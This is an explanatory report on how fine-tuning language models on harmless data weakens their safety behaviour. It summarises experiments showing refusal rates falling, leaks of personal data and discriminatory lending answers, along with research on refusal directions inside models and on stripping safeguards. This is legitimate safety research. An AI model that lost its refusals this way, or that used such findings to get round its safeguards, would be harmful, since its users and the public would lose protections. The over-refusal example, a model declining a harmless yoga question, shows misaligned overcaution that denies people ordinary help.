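# Safety checks after fine-tuning: who tests an AI model once an organisation has adapted it

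## What changes when an organisation customises a model?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers set during training. Few organisations can afford to train such a model from scratch, so most use one built by a company such as OpenAI, Google or Meta. Some then train it further on their own data, such as a bank's correspondence or a law firm's contracts. This further training, called fine-tuning, changes the weights. The company that built the model will usually have tested it for safety, but it ran those tests before the weights were changed.

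The developer is the company that made the starting model. The adapting organisation supplies the data and purpose for customising it, and the result is the adapted model. Sometimes a third company, called a fine-tuning service, runs the training on request.

### How a model comes by its abilities and its safety behaviour

Training begins with pretraining, in which software feeds the model an enormous body of text gathered by the developer. At each point the software compares the model's prediction with the word, or part of a word, that comes next, and adjusts the weights to make the right continuation slightly more probable. After trillions of these adjustments, the weights encode grammar, facts, programming and much else, including some knowledge that could help a person do harm. At this stage the model simply continues text. It may follow a question with an answer or with more questions,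 and it does not reliably refuse dangerous requests.

The developer then trains the model on example requests paired with good replies, which is called instruction training. Some of the examples are harmful requests where the good reply is a refusal. In preference training, people or another AI model compare two replies to the same request, and the software adjusts the weights to make the preferred kind of reply more likely. Developers use these stages to shape the model's tone, how useful it is and which requests it refuses. An engineer cannot lock a "refusal module" before changing the rest, because the tendency to refuse is stored in the same set of weights as grammar and arithmetic.

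Developers test at several points, but the safety results they publish with a release generally describe the model after all this training. In a basic test, testers send the model harmful requests and measure the share it declines, called the refusal rate. SORRY-Bench, a public test, has 440 such requests in 44 categories, from threats to unqualified medical advice. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses it to test several models. Scoring answers by hand is slow, so testers often use a judge model, an AI model that classifies another model's answers as safe or unsafe. Careful testers also send harmless requests that look harmful, such as how to kill a frozen process on a computer. Declining these is called over-refusal, and it makes a model less useful.

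A developer that hosts its own model can add filters, which are separate programs or models that screen what goes in and what comes out. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes developers combining safeguards in training, at deployment and in later monitoring, so that the failure of one does less damage. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it and change it without the developer's involvement, but the download includes only the safeguards trained into the weights, not the filters and monitoring on the developer's servers.

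### Ways to customise a model

Some kinds of customisation leave the weights alone and others do not.

| Method | What the organisation does | Do the weights change? |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Writes standing instructions that accompany every conversation | No |
| Document retrieval (often "RAG") | Connects a search tool that puts relevant passages in front of the model with each question | No |
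| Supervised fine-tuning | Trains on requests paired with the replies it wants | Yes |
| Preference fine-tuning | Trains on pairs of replies, one marked as better | Yes |
| Reinforcement fine-tuning | Has the model attempt tasks, scores the attempts and trains towards the high scores | Yes |
| Continued pretraining | Resumes next-word training on bulk text from its field | Yes |
| Model merging | Combines the weights of two or more models, for example by averaging them | Yes |

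A system prompt or a retrieved document can change a model's answers a great deal, but the weights remain the ones the developer tested, and deleting the prompt restores the starting model. Quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits to save memory, is a borderline case because it changes the weights slightly, though nobody intends a change in behaviour. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026), a study of records from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, treats quantization as one of four recorded ways in which one public model descends from another. The others are fine-tuning, merging and adapters, which are small sets of added weights.

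The best-known adapter method is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It is a cheap way of carrying out most of the training in the table. Ordinary fine-tuning is expensive because every weight can move, and the training software typically has to store two running averages for each weight on top of the weight itself. *LoRA* (2021), the paper in which Hu and colleagues introduced the method, avoids most of this by freezing the original weights and training a compact correction to them. For one layer of the model with weight matrix W, the adapted layer uses

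W′ = W + BA

If W has n_out rows and n_in columns, then B has n_out rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n_in columns, where r, the rank, is small. LoRA trains only B and A, which together have r × (n_in + n_out) weights, while full fine-tuning trains all n_in × n_out weights in W. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives a layer width of 4,096 and a rank of 8 as typical sizes. For a square layer of that width, LoRA trains 8 × 8,192 = 65,536 weights, about 0.4 percent of the 16,777,216 in the full matrix. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the number of trained weights by a factor of up to 10,000 and the memory needed by a factor of three. Across the models they tried, quality matched or beat that of full fine-tuning.

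Although B and A together contain only 0.4 percent as many entries as W, their product BA is the same size as W, so after training every one of the 16.8 million entries in W′ may differ from its counterpart in W. The low rank means the correction can respond to only eight combinations of the layer's inputs, but it does not limit how large the change can be. An organisation can keep B and A in a small separate file and switch them off when needed, or add BA to W permanently, which lets the adapted model run as fast as the starting model.

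### One clinic, from download to launch

Suppose a clinic receives several hundred messages a day from patients and wants a model to draft replies for its nurses. The clinic would go through the usual stages of customising the model, and somebody could test for safety at each one.

1. The developer trains the model, tests it and publishes the weights with a model card, a document that describes the model and often reports test results. The developer probably has more money and expertise for testing than anyone later in the chain. It knows nothing about the clinic.

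2. The clinic downloads the model. It has chosen an open-weight one because patient messages may not leave its own computers, a kind of constraint that Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, also met among the companies they interviewed. The copy need not come from the developer. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, describe a growing layer of intermediaries who compress, fine-tune and repackage other people's models. Such an intermediary could test its own version. The clinic could test the download before changing anything, which would give it a baseline.

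3. Staff assemble 15,000 past messages with the nurses' replies and strip out the names. A clinician can read a sample for wrong advice and for private details that slipped through.

4. An engineer, on staff or under contract, runs the training with LoRA. The job is modest. Fraser and colleagues trained on 14,624 question-and-answer pairs, went through them five times on a single type of data-centre chip, and saved a copy of the model after each pass. Every saved copy is something the engineer could test.

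5. The clinic evaluates the adapted model. The obvious check is whether its drafts are any good on messages held back from training. A safety check would repeat the harmful requests from stage 2, add some that fit the setting (a patient asking how much of a drug would be fatal, for instance), and compare the scores. The clinic could do this itself or hire an outside tester. If it will not launch until the model passes, it has a release gate.

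6. A software supplier connects the model to the patient portal and adds a system prompt, a search over the clinic's leaflets and perhaps a filter. The supplier or the clinic can test the assembled system, which may behave differently from the model alone.

7. After launch the nurses read each draft before sending it and can report the bad ones. When the clinic retrains on newer messages a year later, the weights change again, and the results from stage 5 describe a model no longer in use.

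If the clinic had sent its data to a fine-tuning service, the service would have run stage 4 on its own machines. It could have screened the messages first and tested the adapted model before making it available. The clinic might never have held the weights.

No test after stage 1 is technically required, since the training software runs just as well without it, and the developer of an open-weight model will often not know that the clinic exists. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), an analysis of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, traced family trees from parent models to their fine-tuned descendants. It found that the model cards documenting them tend to get shorter from parent to descendant and rely more on templates and automatically generated text.

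### How common fine-tuning is

The best recent figures come from a survey that the software company Notion, the investment firm Amplify Partners and the cloud company Vercel ran between 16 May and 15 June 2026. It drew 1,053 responses from people who build products with AI. To adapt or improve a model's behaviour, 80 percent said they used prompting, 49 percent retrieval, 26 percent fine-tuning and 22 percent reinforcement learning. Respondents could pick several answers, so the shares for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning overlap to an unknown extent and cannot be added. Separately, 17 percent said their team had fine-tuned an open-weight model. In *The 2026 State of AI Engineering*, a talk on the same survey, Yaron (2026) reported that 48 percent had no fine-tuning pipeline.

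About 68 percent of those respondents worked in organisations with fewer than 100 people, and founders and chief technology officers were the largest group. The figures are therefore a poor guide to hospitals or banks, and they are not an estimate for the industry. It is also unclear whether fine-tuning is becoming more or less common. *The 2025 AI Engineering Report* (Yaron, 2025) put the share who fine-tune at 41 percent a year earlier, but the two surveys reached different people and may have worded the question differently. A decline would fit the market, where OpenAI, for example, is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform to new training jobs in January 2027.

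Other surveys give similar figures. In LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, a survey with 1,340 responses from late 2025, 57 percent of organisations did no fine-tuning, so at most 43 percent did. LangChain sells tools for building agents (AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps), and 63 percent of its respondents worked in technology. The data community DataTalks.Club put the share that fine-tuned at 29 percent in its 2025–2026 survey. Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams with agents in production or pilot use and found that 14 used off-the-shelf models without changing the weights, while five used supervised fine-tuning. They recruited partly through their own professional networks and warn against treating their numbers as fixed estimates of prevalence.

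So in samples that lean towards small technology firms, somewhere between a quarter and two fifths of people who build with AI fine-tune models. The share must be far lower among businesses in general. *AI Adoption Research*, based on telephone interviews with 3,500 businesses commissioned by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in early 2025, found 16 percent using AI of any kind and few developing it in-house. Adoption has since climbed, and the ONS, Britain's statistics office, puts it at around 35 percent of businesses with ten or more employees in June 2026. Neither figure measures fine-tuning, and DSIT's sample left out the health sector, which would include the clinic.

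Public model counts are a poor measure of how many adapted models are in use. Hugging Face hosted about 1.88 million models when Longpre and colleagues studied it, but more than a million of them fell below their threshold of 200 downloads, and the remaining 851,000 accounted for 97.6 percent of all downloads. Many uploads are experiments that hardly anyone uses, while a model that a clinic trains and keeps on its own server never appears on the site. The site does give some idea of who is fine-tuning models. *When Models Meet Users* (2026), a study of its discussion threads, found that talk of fine-tuning clusters around smaller models, and that roughly a fifth of those threads come from users who need help with the process.

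### The assumption that a tested model stays safe

An organisation that fine-tunes a model and launches it without a second safety test is assuming that a model tested before adaptation is still safe afterwards. The clinic is running W + BA, but the developer tested only W. The assumption has some plausibility because the clinic's messages are harmless, LoRA trains a fraction of a percent of the weights, and the adapted model may answer ordinary questions much as the starting model does.

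Fraser and colleagues found more harmful answers after fine-tuning on harmless data. They think most well-intentioned developers of adapted models are probably unaware that safety may have dropped. They did not survey anyone, but their guess seems fair, since newcomers to fine-tuning are still asking how to get the training to run. Safety drift is the change in measured safety behaviour, for better or worse, between the starting model and the adapted model. Measuring it requires running the same test on both models, and the starting model's developer can have supplied at most the result for the starting model.

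## Does fine-tuning on harmless data make a model less safe?

Fine-tuning on harmless data often makes a model less safe, though the size of the effect varies widely. Researchers have compared many models fine-tuned this way with the models they started from. The fine-tuned models usually refused fewer harmful requests, and the drop in refusal rate ranged from zero to about 65 percentage points. Some fine-tuned models were safer, and many did better on one safety test and worse on another.

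### Early tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2

The first clear evidence came from Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could adapt through OpenAI's own service, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta with seven billion weights. They trained both on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used public collections of instructions paired with helpful replies, to imitate a customer with no bad intentions. For Llama-2 they added LLaVA-Instruct, which teaches a model to discuss pictures. Each run went through its collection once, and the Llama-2 runs used the officially recommended settings.

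The researchers tested safety with 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. They sent these to each model before and after fine-tuning, with the same system prompt both times, so that a change of prompt could not explain a change in the answers. The judge model, GPT-4, scored every answer from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. The table gives the share of answers that scored 5.

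| Starting model | Harmless training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Llama-2's 0.3 percent is one answer out of 330, and its 16.1 percent is 53. The "before" figures for a single model differ slightly because each collection comes with its own system prompt. All five combinations got worse, and for both models safety fell furthest on requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning.

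Training settings also mattered. Llama-2 generally became even more harmful when the researchers used smaller batches of examples and raised the learning rate, which controls how far each adjustment moves the weights. Extra passes through the data did not necessarily make it more harmful. An engineer at the clinic could therefore get a different safety result from the same patient messages by changing a setting.

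Alpaca and Dolly are harmless datasets, but they are not much like a clinic's or bank's correspondence. They train a model to follow instructions on all sorts of subjects, and a narrower dataset might do less damage.

In May 2024, Robust Intelligence, an AI security company that now belongs to Cisco, tested more specialised models. It reported the results in a press release, *Fine-Tuning Breaks Model Alignment and Introduces New Vulnerabilities* (2024), and Cisco has published a fuller account. The company tested the original Llama-2-7B and three versions that Microsoft researchers had already adapted to biomedicine, finance and law. It sent each model 250 jailbreak requests, which are harmful requests worded to get round a model's safeguards, and scored each answer from 0 to 4 for understanding, compliance and harm.

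The original model scored above 1 for harm on 1.6 percent of the requests, or four of the 250, while the three adapted versions did so on 26.4, 26.8 and 27.6 percent. The original also understood the requests slightly better than the adapted versions did, so its low harm score did not come from misunderstanding them. The company's headline figure, that adapted models were over 22 times more likely to answer harmfully, is a ratio of odds; the share of harmful answers rose about 17-fold.

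Cisco sells a product for testing AI models and recommends that product at the end of its account. The numbers may still be right, but the design supports a weaker conclusion than "specialising a model in law makes it unsafe". The Microsoft researchers had continued training on large amounts of specialist text rewritten as reading-comprehension exercises, which is more extensive training than a LoRA run on a few thousand messages. They had also mixed in general instructions, in ratios of 1:1 or 1:2. The three adapted models scored almost identically, so the shared training method may explain more of the change than the biomedical, financial or legal content.

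### An audit of 100 models

Both early tests covered few models, and each used only one set of harmful requests. *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* (Khan, Winecoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 models. These included medical and legal adaptations already in wide use, further adaptations made under controlled conditions, and the starting models for comparison. Including widely used models is valuable because a laboratory experiment can produce a badly trained model that nobody would launch. The researchers ran general safety tests and domain-specific tests.

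They found large changes, and models frequently improved on some tests while getting worse on others. For many adapted models, the verdict on whether they became safer or less safe therefore depends on which test an organisation runs.

These results are less alarming than those from 2023 in one respect, because fine-tuning did not lower every score. But erratic changes are harder to manage than a consistent drop. If every adapted model lost about ten points, an organisation could choose a starting model that scored ten points higher than it needed and skip testing the adapted one. Because the changes vary so much, the starting model's score is a poor guide to the adapted model's. Khan and colleagues conclude that organisations need to evaluate the adapted model itself, in conditions that resemble its actual use.

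### How the drop varies with the model and the data

Publicly released models differ in their starting points, data and training methods, so an audit of them cannot easily show what causes the differences it finds. In *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) kept the training method fixed and varied the starting points and data. They work at Lexsi Labs, which released the SafeTune software described in the paper and offers commercial licences for it, so they too stand to gain if the problem is real.

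The researchers trained LoRA adapters for four open-weight models of three to eight billion weights, with a single pass through each harmless dataset. The datasets covered mathematics, programming, general instructions (Dolly again), medicine and law. They used the medical and legal data only with the two Llama models, giving 16 combinations of model and dataset. For each combination, they measured the refusal rate on seven sets of harmful requests and took the unweighted average. The table shows the starting refusal rate and the change after training, in percentage points.

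| Starting model | Refusal rate before | Mathematics | Code | General instructions | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | – | – |

Refusal fell in 15 of the 16 adapted models and did not change in the other. The median drop was about 25 points. Fine-tuning on mathematics did little damage to any of the four models, while fine-tuning on general instructions did a lot to all of them. This suggests that Qi and colleagues used one of the more damaging kinds of harmless data.

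The subject of the training data does not reliably predict how far a model's safety will drift, and the results for code show this most clearly. After fine-tuning on code, Qwen3-4B barely changed, while Llama-3.2-3B went from refusing 78.1 percent of harmful requests to refusing 13.6 percent. The starting model is not a reliable predictor either, since the smaller Llama's refusal rate fell more than the larger one's on code and law but less on medicine.

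The size of the drop can also be misleading without the final score. After training on general instructions, Llama-3.1-8B had lost more points than Qwen3-4B but still refused more of the harmful requests (40.4 percent against 34.4) because it had started with a higher refusal rate.

Each entry comes from a single training run. Fraser and colleagues found surprising variation in safety scores after seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up, so a gap of two or three points between entries means little. Such variation is much less likely to explain why almost every entry is negative and 11 of the 16 exceed 15 points. The results could still differ with full fine-tuning, longer training or another LoRA rank.

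In a case study close to the clinic example, Seth and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. The model's refusal rate fell from 87.0 to 57.5 percent on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, and from 96.0 to 81.5 percent on a second set, AdvBench. It began to answer questions about making illegal drugs, for example. Its score on medical exam questions fell only from 52.5 to 50.6 percent, so a clinic that tested only medical knowledge would have seen almost no change.

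### Customer messages, other languages and images

Organisations often adapt small models for customer support, and support messages are among the most harmless kinds of training data. In *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, Choudhari and Singh trained open chat models with up to eight billion weights on 5,000 real pairs of messages from booking support. They prepared three versions of the data: one with personal information removed, one with it left in, and one with it left in and the two speakers' roles swapped. They tested the models on SORRY-Bench and on a set of philosophical questions unrelated to bookings.

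Before training, the models strongly refused only 42.6 percent of the harmful requests on average. After training, the figure fell below 10 percent. The models trained on personal information did worst, and at least a tenth of their answers were harmful and also leaked personal details. When asked the philosophical questions, adapted models often returned to the subject of bookings, and those trained on personal information sometimes included customers' identifying details in unrelated answers. Swapping the roles reduced the leaks somewhat but did not reliably restore the refusals.

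Choudhari and Singh conclude that thorough removal of personal data is a safety measure as well as a legal duty. That seems right for leaks, since a model cannot repeat a phone number that was never in its training data. But it is not a reliable way to prevent the loss of refusals, which fell after training on harmless support messages in general and fell furthest when the messages contained personal data. The clinic is right to strip names from its messages, but it would still need to test for refusals afterwards.

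Nearly all of this work is in English. The exception is *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. The researchers translated harmless training data into nine languages, fine-tuned Llama-3.2, Qwen3 and Gemma-3 models on it, and tested them with a multilingual version of SORRY-Bench. In some settings the adapted models complied with harmful requests four times as often as before fine-tuning.

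The outcome depended on the language of both the training data and the test. Training in a language other than English often changed the model's internal workings less than training in English did, but the resulting models tended towards extremes, either complying too readily or refusing too much. General ability scores did not reflect these changes. If half the clinic's patients write in Polish, the adapted model could pass an English safety test without the clinic knowing how it responds to those patients.

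Fine-tuning on harmless data can also make image generators less safe. Developers try to stop these models from producing nudity or violence, sometimes by altering the weights so that the model no longer draws such content. In *SPQR*, Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025) applied safety methods like this to several versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, then fine-tuned them on harmless pictures. Many of the safeguards broke down, and models produced harmful pictures for prompts that had previously given safe ones, while picture quality stayed high. With most of the stronger safety methods, LoRA did less damage than full fine-tuning, but the weaker methods failed with both.

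Automated classifiers scored the images, so the researchers had three people label 250 of them to check the classifiers' accuracy. Averaged over the categories, the classifiers missed about 11 percent of the unsafe images and wrongly flagged about 10 percent of the safe ones. Those error rates are too low to explain a general collapse.

### Safety beyond refusals

Most of this evidence counts refusals, which are only one part of safety. A model that refused every request would score perfectly on a set of harmful requests but be useless. A model that stops refusing also does not always say something dangerous. In the clinical case study, Seth and colleagues asked the adapted model how a nurse could take controlled drugs from a cabinet without leaving a record. The model repeated a stock sentence about regulatory requirements, which was neither a refusal nor any help. They add that a lower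 refusal rate does not show that a model has gained hazardous knowledge, since the starting model may have had the same knowledge and declined to share it.

These are fair points, but they do not explain away the drop. Qi and colleagues scored how harmful the answers were rather than counting refusals, as did Cisco, and both found large increases. Qi and colleagues also reported that their fine-tuned models still worked and could give high-quality harmful answers.

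Counting refusals can also make an adapted model look safer than it is. Seth and colleagues trained a model on 1,035 loan decisions to help assess credit risk. Its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5 to 87.5 percent, a change that many organisations would accept. The researchers also wrote prompts that pushed the model to break fair-lending rules. It refused 8.3 percent of these before training and none afterwards. The share of answers that justified a decision by a protected characteristic, such as sex or religion, rose from 66.7 to 95.8 percent. The same training improved the model's score for decision quality.

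All the fair-lending percentages fit a set of just 24 prompts. If the set was that size, refusals fell only from two to none, but discriminatory justifications rose from 16 answers to 23, which is harder to dismiss. The starting model already did badly on these prompts. General tests of harmful requests would have given a lender little warning of the problem before or after fine-tuning.

*Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) compares Qwen3-8B with a version fine-tuned on medical text. The fine-tuned version did worse on all six measures: how well it handled irrelevant detail, emotional pressure, the order of events, competing priorities and contradictory information, and whether it treated demographic groups alike. None of these measures involves refusing a request. The comparison covers only one pair of models, so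 it cannot show how common the effect is, but it does show that training on medical text can make a model handle medical information less safely.

How much this matters depends on where an organisation uses the model. At the clinic, nurses read every draft and few patients will ask for help with malware, so a general loss of refusals is probably less dangerous than an increase in wrong or biased medical advice. Qi and colleagues give the example of a model adapted to tutor high-school students, with no teacher reading its answers first. The organisation might trust the starting model's safety training and never notice that the adapted model had lost part of it. Choudhari and Singh make a related point about customer support assistants, which receive emotional, philosophical and hostile messages as well as routine ones.

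### Adapted models that improve

Some adapted models do become safer. The best evidence comes from *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), which tests whether models are suitable for controlling a robot that attends to patients. It pairs medical models with general-purpose counterparts, and in seven of the 14 pairs the medical model violated the safety criteria less often. The medical models' violation rate was 3.4 percentage points lower on average, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.451).

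Results varied widely around the average. The UltraMedical models, built on Llama 3 and 3.1, consistently had fewer violations than their counterparts, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models had more. Google's MedGemma had more violations than its counterpart in the version with 4 billion weights, but fewer in the version with 27 billion.

Fourteen pairs are too few to detect a modest average change in safety, so the p-value doesn't show that medical fine-tuning has no effect. Even if large gains and losses cancel out on average, a hospital may have picked a model that became much less safe. The result does rule out the claim that every medical model is less safe than a general one.

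Half of these models improved, while none of the 16 in the SafeTune comparison did. Differences in the tests may explain this, and the training probably differed as well. Seth and colleagues gave every model the same brief training on harmless examples and nothing else, whereas the makers of a published medical model can spend months on training and may add safety examples. If so, the improvements came from work on safety, and an organisation that runs a single pass over its own messages should not expect them. Comparing finished models cannot settle this, because each pair may differ in several ways at once.

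### Small open models and large proprietary ones

A more serious objection is that almost all the models in these experiments are open-weight models with eight billion weights or fewer, far smaller than the leading systems of 2026. Larger models might keep more of their safety training, or their developers might have trained them more thoroughly for safety. Neither the 16-model comparison nor the booking-support study included a large model, so they can't rule this out. The two MedGemma results are consistent with larger models losing less safety, but they compare only two sizes from one family, which is very weak evidence. In the SafeTune comparison, medical training reduced the safety of the eight-billion-weight Llama more than that of the three-billion one.

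The objection matters little for many organisations that adapt models anyway. Small open models are cheap to train and can run on an organisation's own computers, so the clinic would choose from much the same range of models that these researchers tested.

The evidence on large proprietary models is much thinner, because these comparisons include only one, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its rate of harmful answers rose by 26 points after training on Alpaca, against 16 points for Llama-2, so a model hosted by its developer did no better than a small open one. But these figures describe the service in 2023. GPT-3.5 Turbo is now several generations old, and Qi and colleagues, who shared their results with OpenAI before publication, noted that the company might change its safeguards in response.

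Fine-tuning of proprietary models was already spreading by then. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (2024), a policy brief from the university's institute for human-centred AI, listed OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon as companies that let customers fine-tune their models or had announced plans to. The later experiments on harmless data have mostly used open models, which researchers can download, retrain and test freely. Researchers have also shown that people can deliberately strip safeguards from GPT-4, a larger proprietary model, by fine-tuning it, but this doesn't show what fine-tuning on a bank's letters would do to it.

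A bank that wants to adapt a current proprietary model therefore has little published evidence on how doing so will affect the model's safety. It can't safely assume either the 25-point median drop found among small open models or no drop at all. Independent measurement of OpenAI's models will also get harder in January 2027, when the company's self-serve platform stops accepting new training jobs. Outside researchers will then no longer be able to use the platform to repeat the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiment on newer models.

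## Why can harmless training data weaken a model's safeguards?

Researchers have good evidence that an adapted model still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones internally, and that fine-tuning changes how it acts on that distinction. They disagree about why training on harmless data, such as a clinic's messages, has this effect.

### What the training objective leaves out

Fine-tuning software adjusts the weights to reduce a single number, the loss. For N requests x, each with a reply y that the organisation wants, the loss is

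L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here θ stands for all the weights, and p_θ(y | x) is the probability the model gives to reply y after request x. A reply with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, while one with probability 0.9 adds only 0.11, so training makes the nurses' wording more probable. As Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, set out the problem, a harmless dataset contains neither harmful requests nor examples of refusing them. To protect refusals, the loss would need a second term, such as

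λ × [−(1/M) Σ log p_θ(refusalⱼ | harmful requestⱼ)]

where M is the number of harmful requests and λ sets how much refusals count. Without that term, two sets of weights that reproduce the clinic's messages equally well have the same loss, even if one model refuses every harmful request and the other refuses none.

The missing term explains how refusals can disappear without any warning from the training software. It doesn't explain why refusals weaken more than other abilities, since nothing in the loss protects arithmetic or general knowledge either. Guo and colleagues trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B five times over on just 100 examples from Alpaca, and harmful answers rose from 6.2 to 75.4 percent. The model's score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell from 68.6 to 55.0 percent, a serious but much smaller change.

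LoRA made a large difference in the same experiment. With 100 examples, the LoRA version gave harmful answers 2.4 percent of the time, less often than the starting model. With 5,000 examples, it gave them 44.8 percent of the time. The clinic has 15,000 messages, so it shouldn't count on LoRA to protect its model.

### Refusal as a direction

As a model processes a request, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged these activations over a set of harmful requests and over a set of harmless ones, then subtracted:

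r = (average for harmful requests) − (average for harmless requests)

The result, r, is the refusal direction. In 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights, suppressing this direction largely stopped refusals, while adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. One Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be "dangerous and potentially harmful". This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the activations and saw the behaviour change.

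Attributing refusal to a single direction linked to harm is a simplification. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) examined four models and found that refusal depended on harm in two of them, though the evidence was causal for only one. In a third, refusal tracked moral content more broadly, and the results for the fourth were unclear.

*RefusalGuard* (2026) describes two ways fine-tuning could disturb refusal. Harmful requests may produce activations further from the region that leads to refusal, or the region may change shape so that a small disturbance can push a request out of it. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) tracked three models through ten training passes over a mixture of reasoning problems and general dialogue. The refusal direction turned steadily away from its original orientation, with the largest change in the early stages. The paper offers this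 shift only as a possible cause of the safety loss.

### Adapted models still distinguish harmful requests

A model might stop refusing harmful requests because it no longer distinguishes them from harmless ones, or because it still does but complies anyway. The refusal rate is the same in both cases. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to tell them apart. The researchers trained the probes on eight starting models, froze them, and applied them to 138 versions of those models fine-tuned on harmless data.

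They took probe readings at the end of the user's request and at the last position before the answer begins. At the end of the request, the probes distinguished harmful from harmless requests about as well as before in every adapted model, with 97 to 113 percent of the original separation. This was true even of a version of Ministral-8B that complied with 91.7 percent of harmful requests.

At the last position before the answer, however, adapted models whose compliance with harmful requests had risen by at least ten percentage points kept a median of 38 percent of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests, against 87 percent for the others. On a scale where the starting model's average harmless request scores 0 and its average harmful request scores 1, a request for help with robbing a bank scored 1.02 in Llama-3.1-8B before fine-tuning. After training on Alpaca, the request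 scored 0.52 and the model complied. After training on maths problems, it scored 1.01 and the model still refused.

Some change at that position is unsurprising, because fine-tuning trains the model's answers and the first word of each answer is computed there. Cao and colleagues therefore built a comparison probe for the length of the request, which is unrelated to harm. That probe lost accuracy too, but its decline followed the loss of refusals much less closely. The harm probe's separation fell almost in step with the rise in compliance (a rank correlation of −0.87), though this doesn't prove that one caused the other. The distinction at the end of the request held up less well on requests from collections the probes had not seen, where the models with weakened refusals kept 84 percent of it.

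Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, reached the same conclusion with a different measurement. They found a "compliance direction" by comparing a model's average activations when it complied with harmful requests and when it refused them. Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on harmless data moved its activations a long way in this direction but hardly changed its internal measure of harm. They showed this in only one model, so most of the support for the general claim comes from the 138 models.

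Guo and colleagues describe the damage as a routing fault, in which the model still detects the harm but its last layers no longer turn that detection into a refusal. As evidence, they copied the final layer's activations from a safe model into its fine-tuned version at the start of an answer, which restored 96.9 percent of the safe model's preference for refusing. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the final layer's activations almost entirely determine the next word, so copying them should restore the original first word wherever in the model the damage occurred. Guo and colleagues also found that about ten refusal examples could undo the damage from 100 harmless ones. This is more persuasive, because so few examples could hardly teach a model from scratch what is harmful.

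### How training can drift into safety-related weights

These results describe what changes inside the model but not why harmless training changes it. One proposed explanation starts from the claim that a model's safety behaviour depends on a small part of its weights. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, cite earlier work in which removing a particular 3 percent of a model's weights destroyed its safety behaviour, while removing a random 3 percent had little effect.

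Springer and colleagues argue that harmless training can weaken a model's safeguards even if safety depends on only a few directions in its weights. If 100 directions mattered in a model with eight billion weights, a random change to the weights would put only about one part in 80 million of its squared length into those directions. Training is not random, they argue, because it follows the slope of the loss, which changes during training.

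A model with only two weights, u and s, shows how this could happen. Increasing u improves the new task, while moving s away from zero damages refusals. Both start at zero, and near that point the fine-tuning loss is

L = −u + 0.5us

At the start, the slope in the s direction is 0.5u, which is zero, so the first small step changes only u and does not affect safety. Once u is positive, training starts to lower s because doing so reduces the loss a little further. After training for a time t, u is about t and s is about −0.25t². If the damage to refusals is 4s², it is about 0.016 at t = 0.5 and about 0.25 at t = 1, so doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16.

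The general version replaces the two weights with all of them:

θ(t) − θ(0) ≈ −t g + (t²/2) H g

Here g is the slope of the loss at the start of training, and H describes how that slope changes as the weights move. The first term can have no component in the safety-related directions even when the second does. The distance the weights move in those directions then grows with t², and the damage grows with t⁴, at least early in training.

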